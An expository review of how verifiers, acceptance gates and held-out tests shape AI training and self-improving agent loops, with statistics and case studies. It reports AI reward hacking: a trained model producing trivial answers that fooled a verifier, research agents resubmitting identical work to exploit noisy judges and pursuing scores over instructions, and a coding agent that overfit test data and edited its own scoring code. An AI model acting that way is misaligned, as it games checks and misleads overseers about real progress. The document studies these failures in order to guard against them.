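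### Training on a verifier's verdicts

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem, a verifier compares its final answer with the answer key, and training makes the kinds of answer the verifier accepts more likely. The verifier therefore acts as a gate on what the model learns. If it rejects a correct answer, the model misses a chance to learn, and if it accepts a wrong one, the model learns to produce more like it.

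*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers for mathematics on stored answers and in training. When verifiers built from fixed rules accepted an answer, they were right over 99 per cent of the time, but they rejected about 14 per cent of correct answers. For example, a rule may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". False rejections were more common with stronger models, which solved harder problems and gave more varied answers.

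To recover those lost answers, Huang and colleagues added a small language model that checked only the answers the rules had rejected. They also fine-tuned a copy of this model on sample verifications that had reached the right verdict. On stored answers, the fine-tuned copy had higher precision (the proportion of its acceptances that were correct) and higher recall (the proportion of correct answers that it accepted). They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, with each verifier in turn.

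| Verifier used in training | Precision and recall on answers the rules rejected | Best average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | 55.0 |
| Rules plus the original small model | 0.68 and 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rules plus the fine-tuned small model | 0.73 and 0.62 | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on its own but produced the weaker model. When trained on a second, harder set of problems, the model averaged 55.5 with the fine-tuned verifier and 58.7 with the other one. The comparison is between two verifiers because this kind of training can't run without one. Both results were far better than the 41.0 that Qwen2.5-7B scored before training.

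A gap of a point or two between training runs could be partly chance, but the training record shows what went wrong. Huang and colleagues periodically had GPT-4o grade a sample of answers independently. For about 450 rounds of training, its grades stayed close to the fine-tuned verifier's. Then the verifier's scores rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell steeply, and accuracy on the mathematics tests collapsed. The model had learned to give trivial or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted, a failure known as reward hacking.

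Testing a verifier on stored answers can miss such a weakness because it covers only the answers that models already give. Suppose that the verifier always accepts a certain type of wrong answer, and that one wrong answer in 10,000 is of this type (the numbers are invented). A test on 2,000 stored wrong answers would probably include none of them. During training, however, only this type would earn a reward on problems that the model can't solve. If each round of training doubled its odds relative to unrewarded wrong answers, it would be as common as all of those combined after about 13 rounds.

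Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers on wrong answers designed to fool them. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the type of answer. The original small model accepted 5 to 26 per cent, even though the training run that used it had gone well. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model being trained was not strong enough to find the weakness. A verifier that works in one training run may therefore fail when used to train a more capable model.

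A verifier can be accurate on stored answers and also remain reliable during training. Another verifier, xVerify-3B, was more accurate than the fine-tuned one and accepted only about 1 per cent or less of the main types of trick answer. It gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, so there is less text for an answer to influence. When Huang and colleagues trained with it, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and training did not collapse.

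Fixed rules also miss correct answers, and they miss more as answers become harder to check. On general science questions, the rules recognised only 47 per cent of correct answers, and adding the original type of model-based check raised the trained model's score by 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most in training when answers are difficult to verify.

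### Checks that nobody owns

When several agents share a job, each may leave a check to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders in emergencies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured it in teams of Claude models and compared the same team with and without gates.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose. Either a single agent did the whole job or a project manager divided it among eight coders. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

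The teams caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 for the other two models. The teams also spent less because they caught fewer cases. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but it means "worse" here refers only to the safety goal.

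They then added gates that stopped a coder from finishing a piece of work until a reviewer had approved it. In some runs each coder had a separate reviewer, in others the coders reviewed one another, and in others the manager reviewed everything. They also tried each arrangement with instructions to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. None of these reliably brought the teams back to the single agent's level, though the study does not report that review made the results worse.

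Making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points across the models, compared with the basic team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager increased the gain to 32 points and made it more consistent across models. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not close the gap.

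To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Adjusting for these behaviours shrank the average difference between single agents and teams from 24 points to 4. The safety lead appeared to work by restoring the missing checks. The written specification had little effect on testing and seems to have made the coders more cautious. This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between arrangements, because the researchers assigned the arrangements but only observed the behaviours.

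The results were less clear-cut on a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles. The teams again did worse on safety, this time by recommending more misinformation, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Combining a lead with a specification was again the most reliable remedy, but missing checks consistently explained the gap for only one model.

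Teams without reviewers also checked too little, so the experiment doesn't show that agents became careless because they expected a gate to catch their mistakes. Dividing the work was enough to cause the problem, since each coder received one module and mostly stayed within it. Approving eight modules separately doesn't establish that the whole program is safe.

Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly concluded that, among human workers, each task should be the responsibility of just one person. Their proof concerns pay and effort, which do not apply to a team of Claude models, so the agreement is only suggestive. In both cases, though, the remedy is to assign the neglected task to a particular person or model, which a gate on the other tasks does not do.

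## Keeping whatever scores higher: how repeated use of one test rewards luck

When a gate's score depends partly on luck and the producer makes enough attempts, a loop can drift away from real quality even if the producer isn't trying to pass the check.

An accept-if-better loop usually scores every change on the same set of test cases. These are a sample of the work the system will do, so any version may do better or worse on them than it would in general. If the producer or the judge is a language model, the same version's score may also vary from one run to the next. A loop that keeps the highest score therefore favours versions that were lucky.

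### The best of many equal versions

Suppose the shop's owner tries 20 sets of instructions for the coding agent and scores each on 100 old bug reports. All 20 are equally good, and with any of them the agent fixes 80 per cent of bugs in the long run. A score on m reports has a standard error (the typical distance between the score and the truth) of

√(p(1 − p) / m)

where p is the true success rate. Here that is 4 percentage points. Each version's score is 80 plus its own error, so choosing the highest score means choosing the largest error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard errors above zero. For 200 versions it is about 2.7.

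| Equal versions tried | Average largest error, in standard errors | Average best score on 100 reports | Average best score on 400 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 84.1% | 82.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 91.0% | 85.5% |

After 20 tries, the owner would see a gain of 7.5 points from instructions that make no difference. Using four times as many reports halves the false gain. The gap between versions will usually be smaller than in the table, because some of the luck affects every version scored on the same reports. If the 100 reports happen to be easy, every version scores well and none gains an advantage.

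Choosing the luckiest of several equal versions does no damage, since the shop still fixes 80 per cent of its bugs. The damage comes when most of the proposed changes are harmful. A change that lowers true performance by one standard error of the measured difference will still look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time, and when it does, the apparent gain averages about half a standard error. A loop that tried 200 such changes, each on new cases, would keep about 32 of them and record each one as an improvement.

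### Real improvements that look like failures

A lucky score also becomes the score that later changes have to beat. Suppose the shop's current instructions scored 87 out of 100 by luck, although their true rate is 80 per cent. The owner then tries instructions with a true rate of 84 per cent. These have to score at least 88 to replace the current version, which they will do only about one time in six. If the current version had scored its true 80, the better instructions would have replaced it about five times in six.

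Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect "lock-in". It depends on how much of the current version's luck the next version shares. A small rewording may succeed on the same cases that the current version passed by luck, while a new approach lacks that advantage, so lock-in could favour minor changes over larger ones. It can also help keep out harmful changes, because they have to beat the same inflated score.

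### Controlled experiments with small test sets

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) measured how many useless changes a loop keeps. Small Qwen2.5 models answered school mathematics problems while another model proposed one edit to their instructions per round. The loop scored each edit on the same 40 problems. Shawn then tested every accepted edit on 120 problems the loop never used, and counted an edit as false if it did not raise accuracy on them.

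In one set of runs, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied from run to run. The accept-if-better loop kept an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, depending on the model, and 72 to 100 per cent of them were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest lost none. All of the largest model's accepted edits were false, so most of them must have had little effect.

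In the other runs, Shawn planted a harmful instruction that the loop could remove for a large gain. The loop usually found it but kept other edits too, and 30 to 42 per cent of all the edits it kept were false. For the largest model, accuracy rose by an average of 54 points, with wide variation between runs.

Shawn compared this loop with one that required stronger evidence before keeping an edit. The stricter loop gives the old and new versions the same problems and counts only discordant pairs, the problems that one version solves and the other doesn't. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time the new version wins and halves it each time the new version loses. It keeps the edit only if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run with some losses. For any one edit that is no better than the old version, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most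 5 per cent. With the planted instruction, the stricter loop kept the one real improvement and nothing else, and the largest model gained 74 points with little variation. When Shawn made the planted instruction less harmful, the stricter loop gained 14 points and the ordinary one 18, because the stricter loop also rejected some real improvements.

Hu and Tang's larger study gives less support to strict rules. In their main experiment, planned and recorded in advance, Qwen2.5 models rewrote instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving mathematics problems. The loops chose among rewrites using 16, 64 or 256 test cases, and Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 others.

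The loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points above true accuracy with 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. On the bank messages, the scores of loops with 16 cases rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

But a loop that overstates its progress can still improve results. On the question-sorting task, the smaller of the two models gained 13.7 points with 16 cases and 24.2 with 256. On the mathematics problems, more cases brought no clear benefit. The stricter acceptance rules didn't beat the simple one over whole runs, and using a standard significance test lost much of the gain on question sorting. With 16 cases, such a test at the 5 per cent level needs at least five wins and no losses, so it can't accept an improvement of less than about 31 points. Hu and Tang did not try Shawn's rule in these runs, but they note that it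 would rarely accept anything with 16 cases.

Their evidence for lock-in is indirect. Once a loop had accepted a change, the gains it recorded for later changes were less exaggerated than they would have been with new cases. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because part of each new version's luck only offsets the old version's. However, drawing new cases every round did not improve the final result in three runs of the one setting where they tried it.

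The same overstatement appeared in GEPA, a tool that improves a model's instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. Hu and Tang ran it with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and 16 validation cases. The reported gain was 38.8 points on question sorting and 18.8 on the bank messages, but the real gains were 19.2 and about 1. When they restarted GEPA from its own best instructions, it reported another 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. This doesn't cast doubt on the results GEPA's developers published, which came from separate test sets.

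A larger validation set made GEPA's reports far more accurate but did not detectably improve its instructions. Scoring each version on more cases left less of the budget for trying new versions.

### The reusable holdout

A held-out set is the usual protection against lucky scores, but it is fully reliable only the first time it is used. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates this with machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions and see how they score on hidden data. When a team changes its model because of a score, the model comes to depend on the hidden data, so the score can keep rising while the model gets no better. Hardt points out that a company's internal benchmark carries the same risk.

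Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, and held out half of the records. An imaginary analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label, used the held-out records to confirm them, and combined the best 500 into one predictor. No predictor could be expected to label more than half of new records correctly, but this one scored over 63 per cent on the held-out records because the analyst had used those same records to choose the attributes, and so had picked ones that matched them by chance.

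One remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. The analyst can use the training data freely. When the analyst submits a result to check, Thresholdout compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training figure, so the analyst learns that the result holds up but sees no new number. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering altogether. The threshold also contains noise, which keeps the answers from revealing much about any single record.

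With Thresholdout, the same analyst no longer overfitted the held-out set, and the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the truth. In a second experiment, where the data contained some real patterns, the analyst still found a good predictor.

In theory, the number of results Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of failed checks stays below roughly the square of that size. But by the formula in the proof, checking 100 results to within 10 points, with 95 per cent confidence and the fewest possible failed checks allowed, would take about 1.4 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the formula's constants for practical use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 cases. Someone with 40 or 100 test cases can still use the idea, but they don't have enough cases for the guarantee to hold.

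### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simpler method for cases where people need to know only the best result so far. They state it in terms of error rates. For scores, where higher is better, it works as follows:

1. The organiser sets a margin, such as 2 points.
2. A team submits its predictions, and the organiser scores them privately on the hidden data.
3. The first score goes out rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. After that, the organiser releases a new score, rounded in the same way, only if it beats the last released score by more than the margin.
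4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old score.

Here is an invented example with a margin of 2 points:

| Submission | Private score | Score the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7 | 80 |
| 2 | 81.6 | 80 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 80 |
| 4 | 83.1 | 84 |
| 5 | 85.4 | 84 |

The team can't tell that its second submission scored slightly higher than its third, so it can't build on a difference that may be luck. Because scores run from 0 to 100, a margin of 2 points allows only about 50 new scores to be released, however many times the team submits. This limits how much the hidden data can influence the team's work.

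Suppose a team submits k times and the organiser scores each submission on n hidden cases. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the Ladder's best released score is then at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, a determined team can produce an error on the order of √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies that error by ten but raises the Ladder's limit by only about a quarter.

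Choosing a margin in advance is difficult, so they also give a version that calculates its own margin. It compares the new submission with the best previous one case by case and requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference. In a single planned comparison, chance would produce such an improvement about 15 per cent of the time. They call this test a heuristic because repeated submissions break its assumptions.

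To test this version, they simulated a team that submitted random guesses to a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, noted which ones scored better than chance, and combined those by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard scored the combined guesses well above chance, although they were right only half the time on other labels. With the Ladder, the false gain was small.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the contest website Kaggle. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own leaderboard, which had shown little overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse is sometimes harmless because people who act only when a new result is clearly better than the last one are already doing roughly what the Ladder does.

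In an accept-if-better loop, the equivalent is to keep a change only when it beats the current version by a margin, and to hide smaller differences from the producer. This should make the reported score more believable, but Hu and Tang's results give reason not to expect a better final product. The guarantee also assumes that the same submission always gets the same score. A language model's grades may vary, so a producer can gain by resubmitting the same work.

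### Agents that resubmitted the same work

This happened in automated research that Arcadia Impact, an organisation with an AI alignment team, ran in 2026. The team described three tasks as case studies. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a research task and knew how the system would score them. They submitted findings as pull requests, which the other agents could read. The system scored each submission on a held-out measure and posted the result on a leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

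The researchers also questioned the agents during the runs. They copied an agent's conversation, asked the copy what it was trying to do, and had another model rate how well the stated aim matched the purpose of the research. An agent could lie in such an interview, so its answers are only rough evidence of its aim.

The first task was to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as the colour red with a dog and a triangle, so that it could fill in a missing concept. The score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well, but the interviews showed that some agents had taken shortcuts. One had dropped its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the public measure and was optimising the held-out one directly. A third had decided that the held-out measure was mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row,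 hoping for a high score by chance. If ten submissions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. The researchers did not think these shortcuts had spoiled the run as a whole.

In another task, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that people in AI safety were adopting Claude's opinions through their conversations with it. Language models graded each draft. The agents worked out how these judges graded, noticed that the scores varied, and began submitting the same text repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed except in wording and sentence order.

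The researchers told the agents to do good research, but this conflicted with the original instruction to maximise the score, which the agents followed instead. The team later repeated the task with a different Claude model, more time and no intervention, and saw much the same behaviour. The agents did real research at times. One, for example, began collecting data from an online forum after a restart had cleared its context. But when an agent that had gone back to research lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately returned to trying to maximise its score.

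In the most successful run, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that it would survive further training without harming the model's general ability. Early submissions reached the top of the scale almost at once, so the score stopped being useful. The agents then wrote harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that worked. A second run with one fewer agent went much the same way. The researchers think the agents turned to the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise the score.

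That explanation is plausible, but the team did not run the same task with a score that still had room to rise. The three tasks also differed in how easy their results were to check. The blog task may have encouraged bad behaviour by giving the agents a conclusion to argue for. So these cases show what agents did under a leaderboard, but not how much of it the leaderboard caused.

### A tennis-prediction loop

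In March 2026 a developer, Nick Oak, left a coding agent to improve a program that predicts the winners of tennis matches. *How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation* (Oak, 2026) describes a loop of up to 50 rounds that kept a change only if it raised the score. In each round the agent could change the model, and a script then trained it on about 245,000 past matches and tested it on recent ones, 607 men's and 335 women's. The score was the average of the men's and women's ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks wins above losses, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

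| Stage | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.7454 |
| Round 11, the last gain Oak judged honest | 0.7609 |
| Round 33 | 0.8523 |
| After Oak protected the evaluator | 0.7449 |
| After about 200 further rounds | 0.7611 |

Oak considers the first eleven rounds honest because the changes made sense for tennis, such as separate settings for men's and women's matches. After a few rounds without progress, the agent began adding small models for narrow groups of matches, and then for individual tournaments, some of which had only about five matches in the test set. In one round, the agent went from 7 such models to 18 and the score rose by 0.0091. Eventually it changed the code that scored the program's predictions, which was in a file it was allowed to edit. Oak then moved that code out of the agent's reach and made the gate reject any attempt to change it.

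Oak doesn't give a margin of error for judging how much of the first gain was luck, but a standard formula provides a rough one. If the test sets contain about as many wins as losses, the standard error is about 0.020 for the men's score, 0.027 for the women's and 0.017 for their average. The whole gain judged honest, 0.0155, is smaller than all three, and the average accepted change in those rounds added only 0.0014.

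Those figures overstate the noise in a comparison, because every version predicted the same matches. If the errors of two versions had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.007, or about half the gain. The actual correlation is unknown, and some of the gain could still be luck because the loop had chosen the best of several versions.

The rise from 0.7609 to 0.8523 is more than five standard errors, even using the larger figure, so luck alone can't explain it. The agent had fitted the program to particular test matches and then altered the scoring, which is one way a gate can change what the producer works towards. The last score, 0.7611, came from legitimate changes, but those 200 rounds gave the loop many chances to pick a lucky version. Oak reports no result on matches that weren't used in the selection. This was a single observed run,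 and because Oak later also revised how the data was divided, the scores may not be strictly comparable.

### Checking the result on new cases

A final check on unused cases can show how much of a reported gain is real. For loops with 16 selection cases, Hu and Tang scored the starting version and a late version on 64 cases the loop had never used. This took about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop and removed the average bias. It reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm an improvement of a few points.

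Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, reports a check of this kind on an agent that answers business questions from a company's database. For some questions, the right response is to ask for clarification or decline. Lee measured the agent on 80 validation tasks six times during development and once more to choose how confident it had to be before it answered. Lee then ran the agent once on 80 test tasks. The table gives the share of tasks handled correctly by the agent and by four simpler systems built on similar models.

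| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with confidence threshold | 73.8% | 53.7% |
| Agent without it | 72.5% | 56.2% |
| Larger model, direct prompt | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| Small model with worked examples | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| Small model with retrieved definitions | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| Small model, direct prompt | 16.3% | 10.0% |

Five of the six systems did worse on the test. The confidence threshold gained one task out of 80 on validation but lost two on the test, and chance could easily explain both differences. The agent with the threshold gave no wrong answers on validation, but 13 of its 37 answers on the test were wrong.

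Reusing the validation tasks can't be the only cause of the drop. The larger model's score fell by 17.5 points, nearly as much as the agent's, although Lee had not tuned it in the same way. The test set contained different types of question. Lee had also removed some phrases from the agent's vocabulary that could only have come from the test questions, and removing them would have lowered its test score. The 20-point fall is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of reuse, and the true effect may be much smaller.

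Testing a change on new cases before accepting it can catch a lucky result early. The developers of a board game used a research loop to improve its computer players, testing proposed strategies against fixed opponents. A number called a seed determined the random parts of each game. On three seeds, a new way of valuing routes across the board gained an average of 0.84 points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −5.17 to 6.84, so this was not strong evidence of a gain. A loop that accepts any higher score would still have kept the change. The developers instead tested it on 12 new seeds, where it lost an average of 0.35 points, and they discarded it. The interval for the second test ran from −1.10 to 0.39, which ruled out an improvement of more than about 0.4 points.

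## Gates that improved results, and scores that fell while the work got better

The second test, which kept the board game's developers from making a useless change, was also a gate. The case for gates is strongest in systems like this one, which revise themselves over many rounds, because a false pass affects every later round while a false rejection means only one missed improvement.

### Refusing harmful revisions

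*VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) compares self-revision with and without a gate. The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, and its harness, meaning the instructions, tools and other software around the model. Each round trained the model and then used records of its failures to propose a change to the harness. The gate ran the newly trained model on the same validation tasks with the old and new harnesses, and kept the new one only if it scored higher. Without the gate, every proposed change took effect.

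They scored the results on held-out tasks from two benchmarks. OfficeQA contains questions about documents, with each answer scored right or wrong. AutomationBench contains office tasks in marketing, finance and personnel, with partial credit.

| System | OfficeQA (109 questions) | AutomationBench (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 32.1% | 50.3% |
| Model training only | 38.8% | 66.1% |
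| Training and ungated revisions | 40.7% | 68.3% |
| Training and gated revisions | 45.3% | 75.2% |

The gated version did best on both. But each row is a single training run, and the last two rows differ by five questions on OfficeQA. The ungated version also beat training alone, so any harm from bad proposals was smaller than the benefit from good ones.

Of the 44 proposals, 25 raised the validation score, 2 tied and 17 lowered it. Qi and colleagues treat the 17 as regressions that the gate blocked. Some of the drops were large, including one on OfficeQA from 60.4 to 49.1 per cent, or six fewer correct answers out of 53. But the only evidence that these proposals were harmful is the gate's own scores, on sets of 53 and 58 tasks. If none of the proposals had made any difference, chance would still have lowered about half of the 42 scores that changed. The held-out results are therefore better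 evidence for the gate than the number of proposals it rejected.

### Trying a change before submitting it

A producer can also run such a check itself. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied an "optimiser", a model that improves a coding agent's harness over six rounds. In two matched runs, the optimiser could also rewrite its own instructions, tools and notes. In one of them, it had a verification tool that let it run a draft on a training task and see whether the program's tests passed.

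Without the tool, no later version beat the starting harness on 50 validation tasks. With it, the selected version fixed 41 per cent of 108 held-out bugs, compared with 34 per cent for the starting harness. Scores came from the benchmark's tests.

Each of these results comes from one run of the optimiser, and the measurement was noisy. The same starting harness scored 34.0 per cent in one set of three evaluations and 31.8 per cent in another. The tool was also optional and could not block a submission, so it was not strictly a gate. It was not necessary for progress either, since an optimiser that could not rewrite itself reached 39.2 per cent without the tool and 39.8 per cent with it. The tool seems to have mattered most when the optimiser could write mistaken lessons into its own instructions.

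Wang and colleagues then gave a fuller set of tools to four published optimisers. When the optimisers could also rewrite themselves, their scores rose in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 10.3 percentage points. These are not 16 independent results, because they come from only four runs, each scored on two test sets at two stages.

With the tools but without self-rewriting, scores fell in 8 of the 16 comparisons. One optimiser's score dropped from 39.2 to 34.6 per cent. It had tested its drafts only on tasks that the agent was already failing, so it could not detect when a draft broke a task that had worked. The self-rewriting version of the same optimiser tested 16 of its 23 drafts on at least one working task, and scored 42.3 per cent. Over 18 runs, the edits that the optimisers submitted broke almost as many validation tasks as they fixed (134 against 148), counting only changes that happened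 again on a rerun.

### Gates on software and releases

*SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a system in which several agents build software together. One gate scores the plan on ten criteria before any agent writes code, and another scores the finished code on ten more. Carbowitz and Kumar compared three arrangements on four tasks from their own benchmark, with four runs per task.

| Arrangement | Defects per task | Tests passed | Warnings from code analysis |
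|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 0.34 | 91.25% | 4.25 |
| Validation of code only | 0.29 | 95.00% | 2.50 |
| Full system, with both gates | 0.20 | 99.75% | 0 |

Quality rose at each step on all three measures, but the full system also schedules the agents' work differently, so the last step shows the combined effect of that change and the extra gate. In the next experiment, on the same four tasks, the fully automatic version of the system averaged 0.47 defects per task, more than the arrangement with no validation had in this one. The gates may well have helped, but a discrepancy of that size makes it hard to say by how much.

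Carbowitz and Kumar repeated the comparison once per task with a smaller model, and overall quality scores again rose, from 58 to 70 to 83 out of 100. The two weaker arrangements scored zero for tests passed because they hadn't written any tests. The overall score therefore depends partly on whether a pipeline produces tests, even if its software works no better. Failures recorded during the system's use include tests written to always pass, which is another reason to want a measure that the agents don't supply.

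*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) provides evidence from a gate in daily use at a company developing a chat assistant for marketing. Each new build had to answer a bank of questions before release. The gate measured five things: task success, memory of the conversation, response time, safety and "evidence coverage" (of the answers that needed a source, the share that appeared to cite one). It promoted a build that met every threshold, held one that narrowly missed, and rejected one that fell far short.

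The gate ran 38 times over four weeks, rejecting the builds in the first two runs and promoting the rest. Both rejected builds had completed all their tasks, but only half of the answers that needed a source appeared to cite one. That share, called evidence coverage, never fell below 86 per cent in later runs. Without this measure, the gate would have released both builds, and the company's ordinary software tests would have passed them too.

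This is an observed series of runs with no comparison group. Maiorano calls the two failures "severe" because coverage fell below the gate's own limit of 56 per cent, not because anyone measured harm to users.

Maiorano also asked two independent people to judge 60 individual answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. One agreed with the gate slightly more often than chance, and the other no more often than chance. Part of the disagreement arose because 16 of the 20 answers that the gate had failed were too slow, which a reader of the text couldn't see. But the gate also did not reliably detect false statements, though it could detect a missing citation. An LLM judge rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults that included invented product features and replies that broke off early.

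### Evidence from outside the transcript

Many gates see only the transcript, the record of what an agent wrote and did. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested how much this matters. Their agent edited the sign-up pages of a web app, and a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up. The simulator ran on a separate network the agent could not reach.

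They compared three gates, each in three runs of six proposed changes. The first relied on the agent's claim that a change was an improvement. The second used a stronger model, which read the page files, the changes and its own past verdicts. The third accepted a change only if the simulator's count rose. All three restored the previous version after a rejection and started from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

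| Gate | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Best average reached | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent predicted that every change would raise sign-ups, so a gate that relied on its predictions accepted everything. The page improved quickly at first, then got worse as the agent added testimonials and other plausible decorations. The stronger model accepted a new section at the top of the page that cut sign-ups by 23, and rejected rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 on the grounds that they might break links. It had access to the page's length and size, but had no way to predict how visitors would respond.

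The simulator gate's record is perfect by definition, and the gate could never lose ground by this measure, because the same simulator decided which changes were helpful. The stronger model's errors are more informative, particularly when compared with its results on a second task. It made no errors on that task, where success meant meeting five written requirements that anyone could check on the page. In an earlier version of that test, the model had received cut-off text and wrongly accepted some changes. Those errors disappeared once Park and Choi supplied the full text, the changes and its earlier verdicts. This supports the explanation for the failures of Im's customer-service verifier, which refused valid requests when its digest left out the relevant facts.

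The simulator gate may also have helped by giving the agent useful numbers. To test this, Park and Choi ran a gate that reported only whether it had accepted each change. It averaged 110, close to the original's 113, so most of the benefit probably came from deciding which version to keep.

Three runs per gate are too few to rank the gates reliably, since the simulator gate's runs ended at 92, 117 and 130. The simulator used the same random numbers every time, so no change could succeed by luck. A real website's figures would vary from week to week, so the same gate would keep some changes that succeeded only by luck. Park and Choi also chose how the imaginary visitors would respond, and different choices would give different error rates.

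One change exposed a weakness in the outside measure. The agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, and the simulator scored this as an improvement because more visitors finished signing up. The stronger model rejected the change on the ground that it would only add unverified accounts. A gate tied to the simulator would approve it, because the simulator counts only sign-ups. Evidence from outside the transcript prevents an agent from passing a gate through persuasion, but the people who built the gate may still have chosen the wrong measure.

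### Checking a step or checking the final answer

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) offers a contrast within one system. The system proposes changes to an existing harness and keeps those that help on a few practice tasks. The changes can include checks at any stage of the work.

Vestrum added a gate for UltraHorizon, a benchmark in which an agent explores an unfamiliar environment to discover its rules. The gate replays the recorded observations before the agent commits to a rule. On one type of environment, the agent scored 70.8 out of 100 with the gate and 64.1 without it, and removing the gate lowered the score in every repetition. The agent scored 56.5 with the original harness, so the gate accounts for nearly half of the improvement on that type of environment.

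Vestrum tested an auditor that re-examined every finished answer on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The auditor changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a vague one. Vestrum did not keep the auditor, but it did keep a check that compares claims with the recorded evidence while the agent is still assembling its material. Switching off that check lowered accuracy on LoCoMo from 75.1 to 73.2 per cent, as scored by an LLM judge with reference answers.

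The pattern was similar on AMA-Bench, which asks about records of an agent's work. An auditor rewrote 82 of 120 final answers, repairing 5 and breaking 9. A check that ran as the agent wrote each note, comparing the note with its source, repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined.

The numbers for the auditors are small. Together they improved 7 answers and spoiled 15, and if improving and spoiling were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time. Parashar and colleagues also measured the auditors during development, using different models from those in the final tests of the early checks. Still, the result fits the arithmetic of repair, and a check on a note or a rule can also stop an error before other work depends on it.

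### A lower score or worse work

A gate can lower a score by removing work that should not have counted. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an automated research system with a registry of verified results. When the researchers removed the registry, the number of accepted papers rose from 3 to 5 out of 10, but 3 of those 5 contained values that did not appear in any record.

Without the registry, five of the ten papers were accepted, but only two of those five were free of untraceable values. With the registry, three were accepted. If those three were sound, the registry raised the number of sound papers from two to three, even though it would look harmful to anyone counting only acceptances. Ten papers are too few to rule out chance in either comparison, but they show how the same change can lower one measure of quality and raise another.

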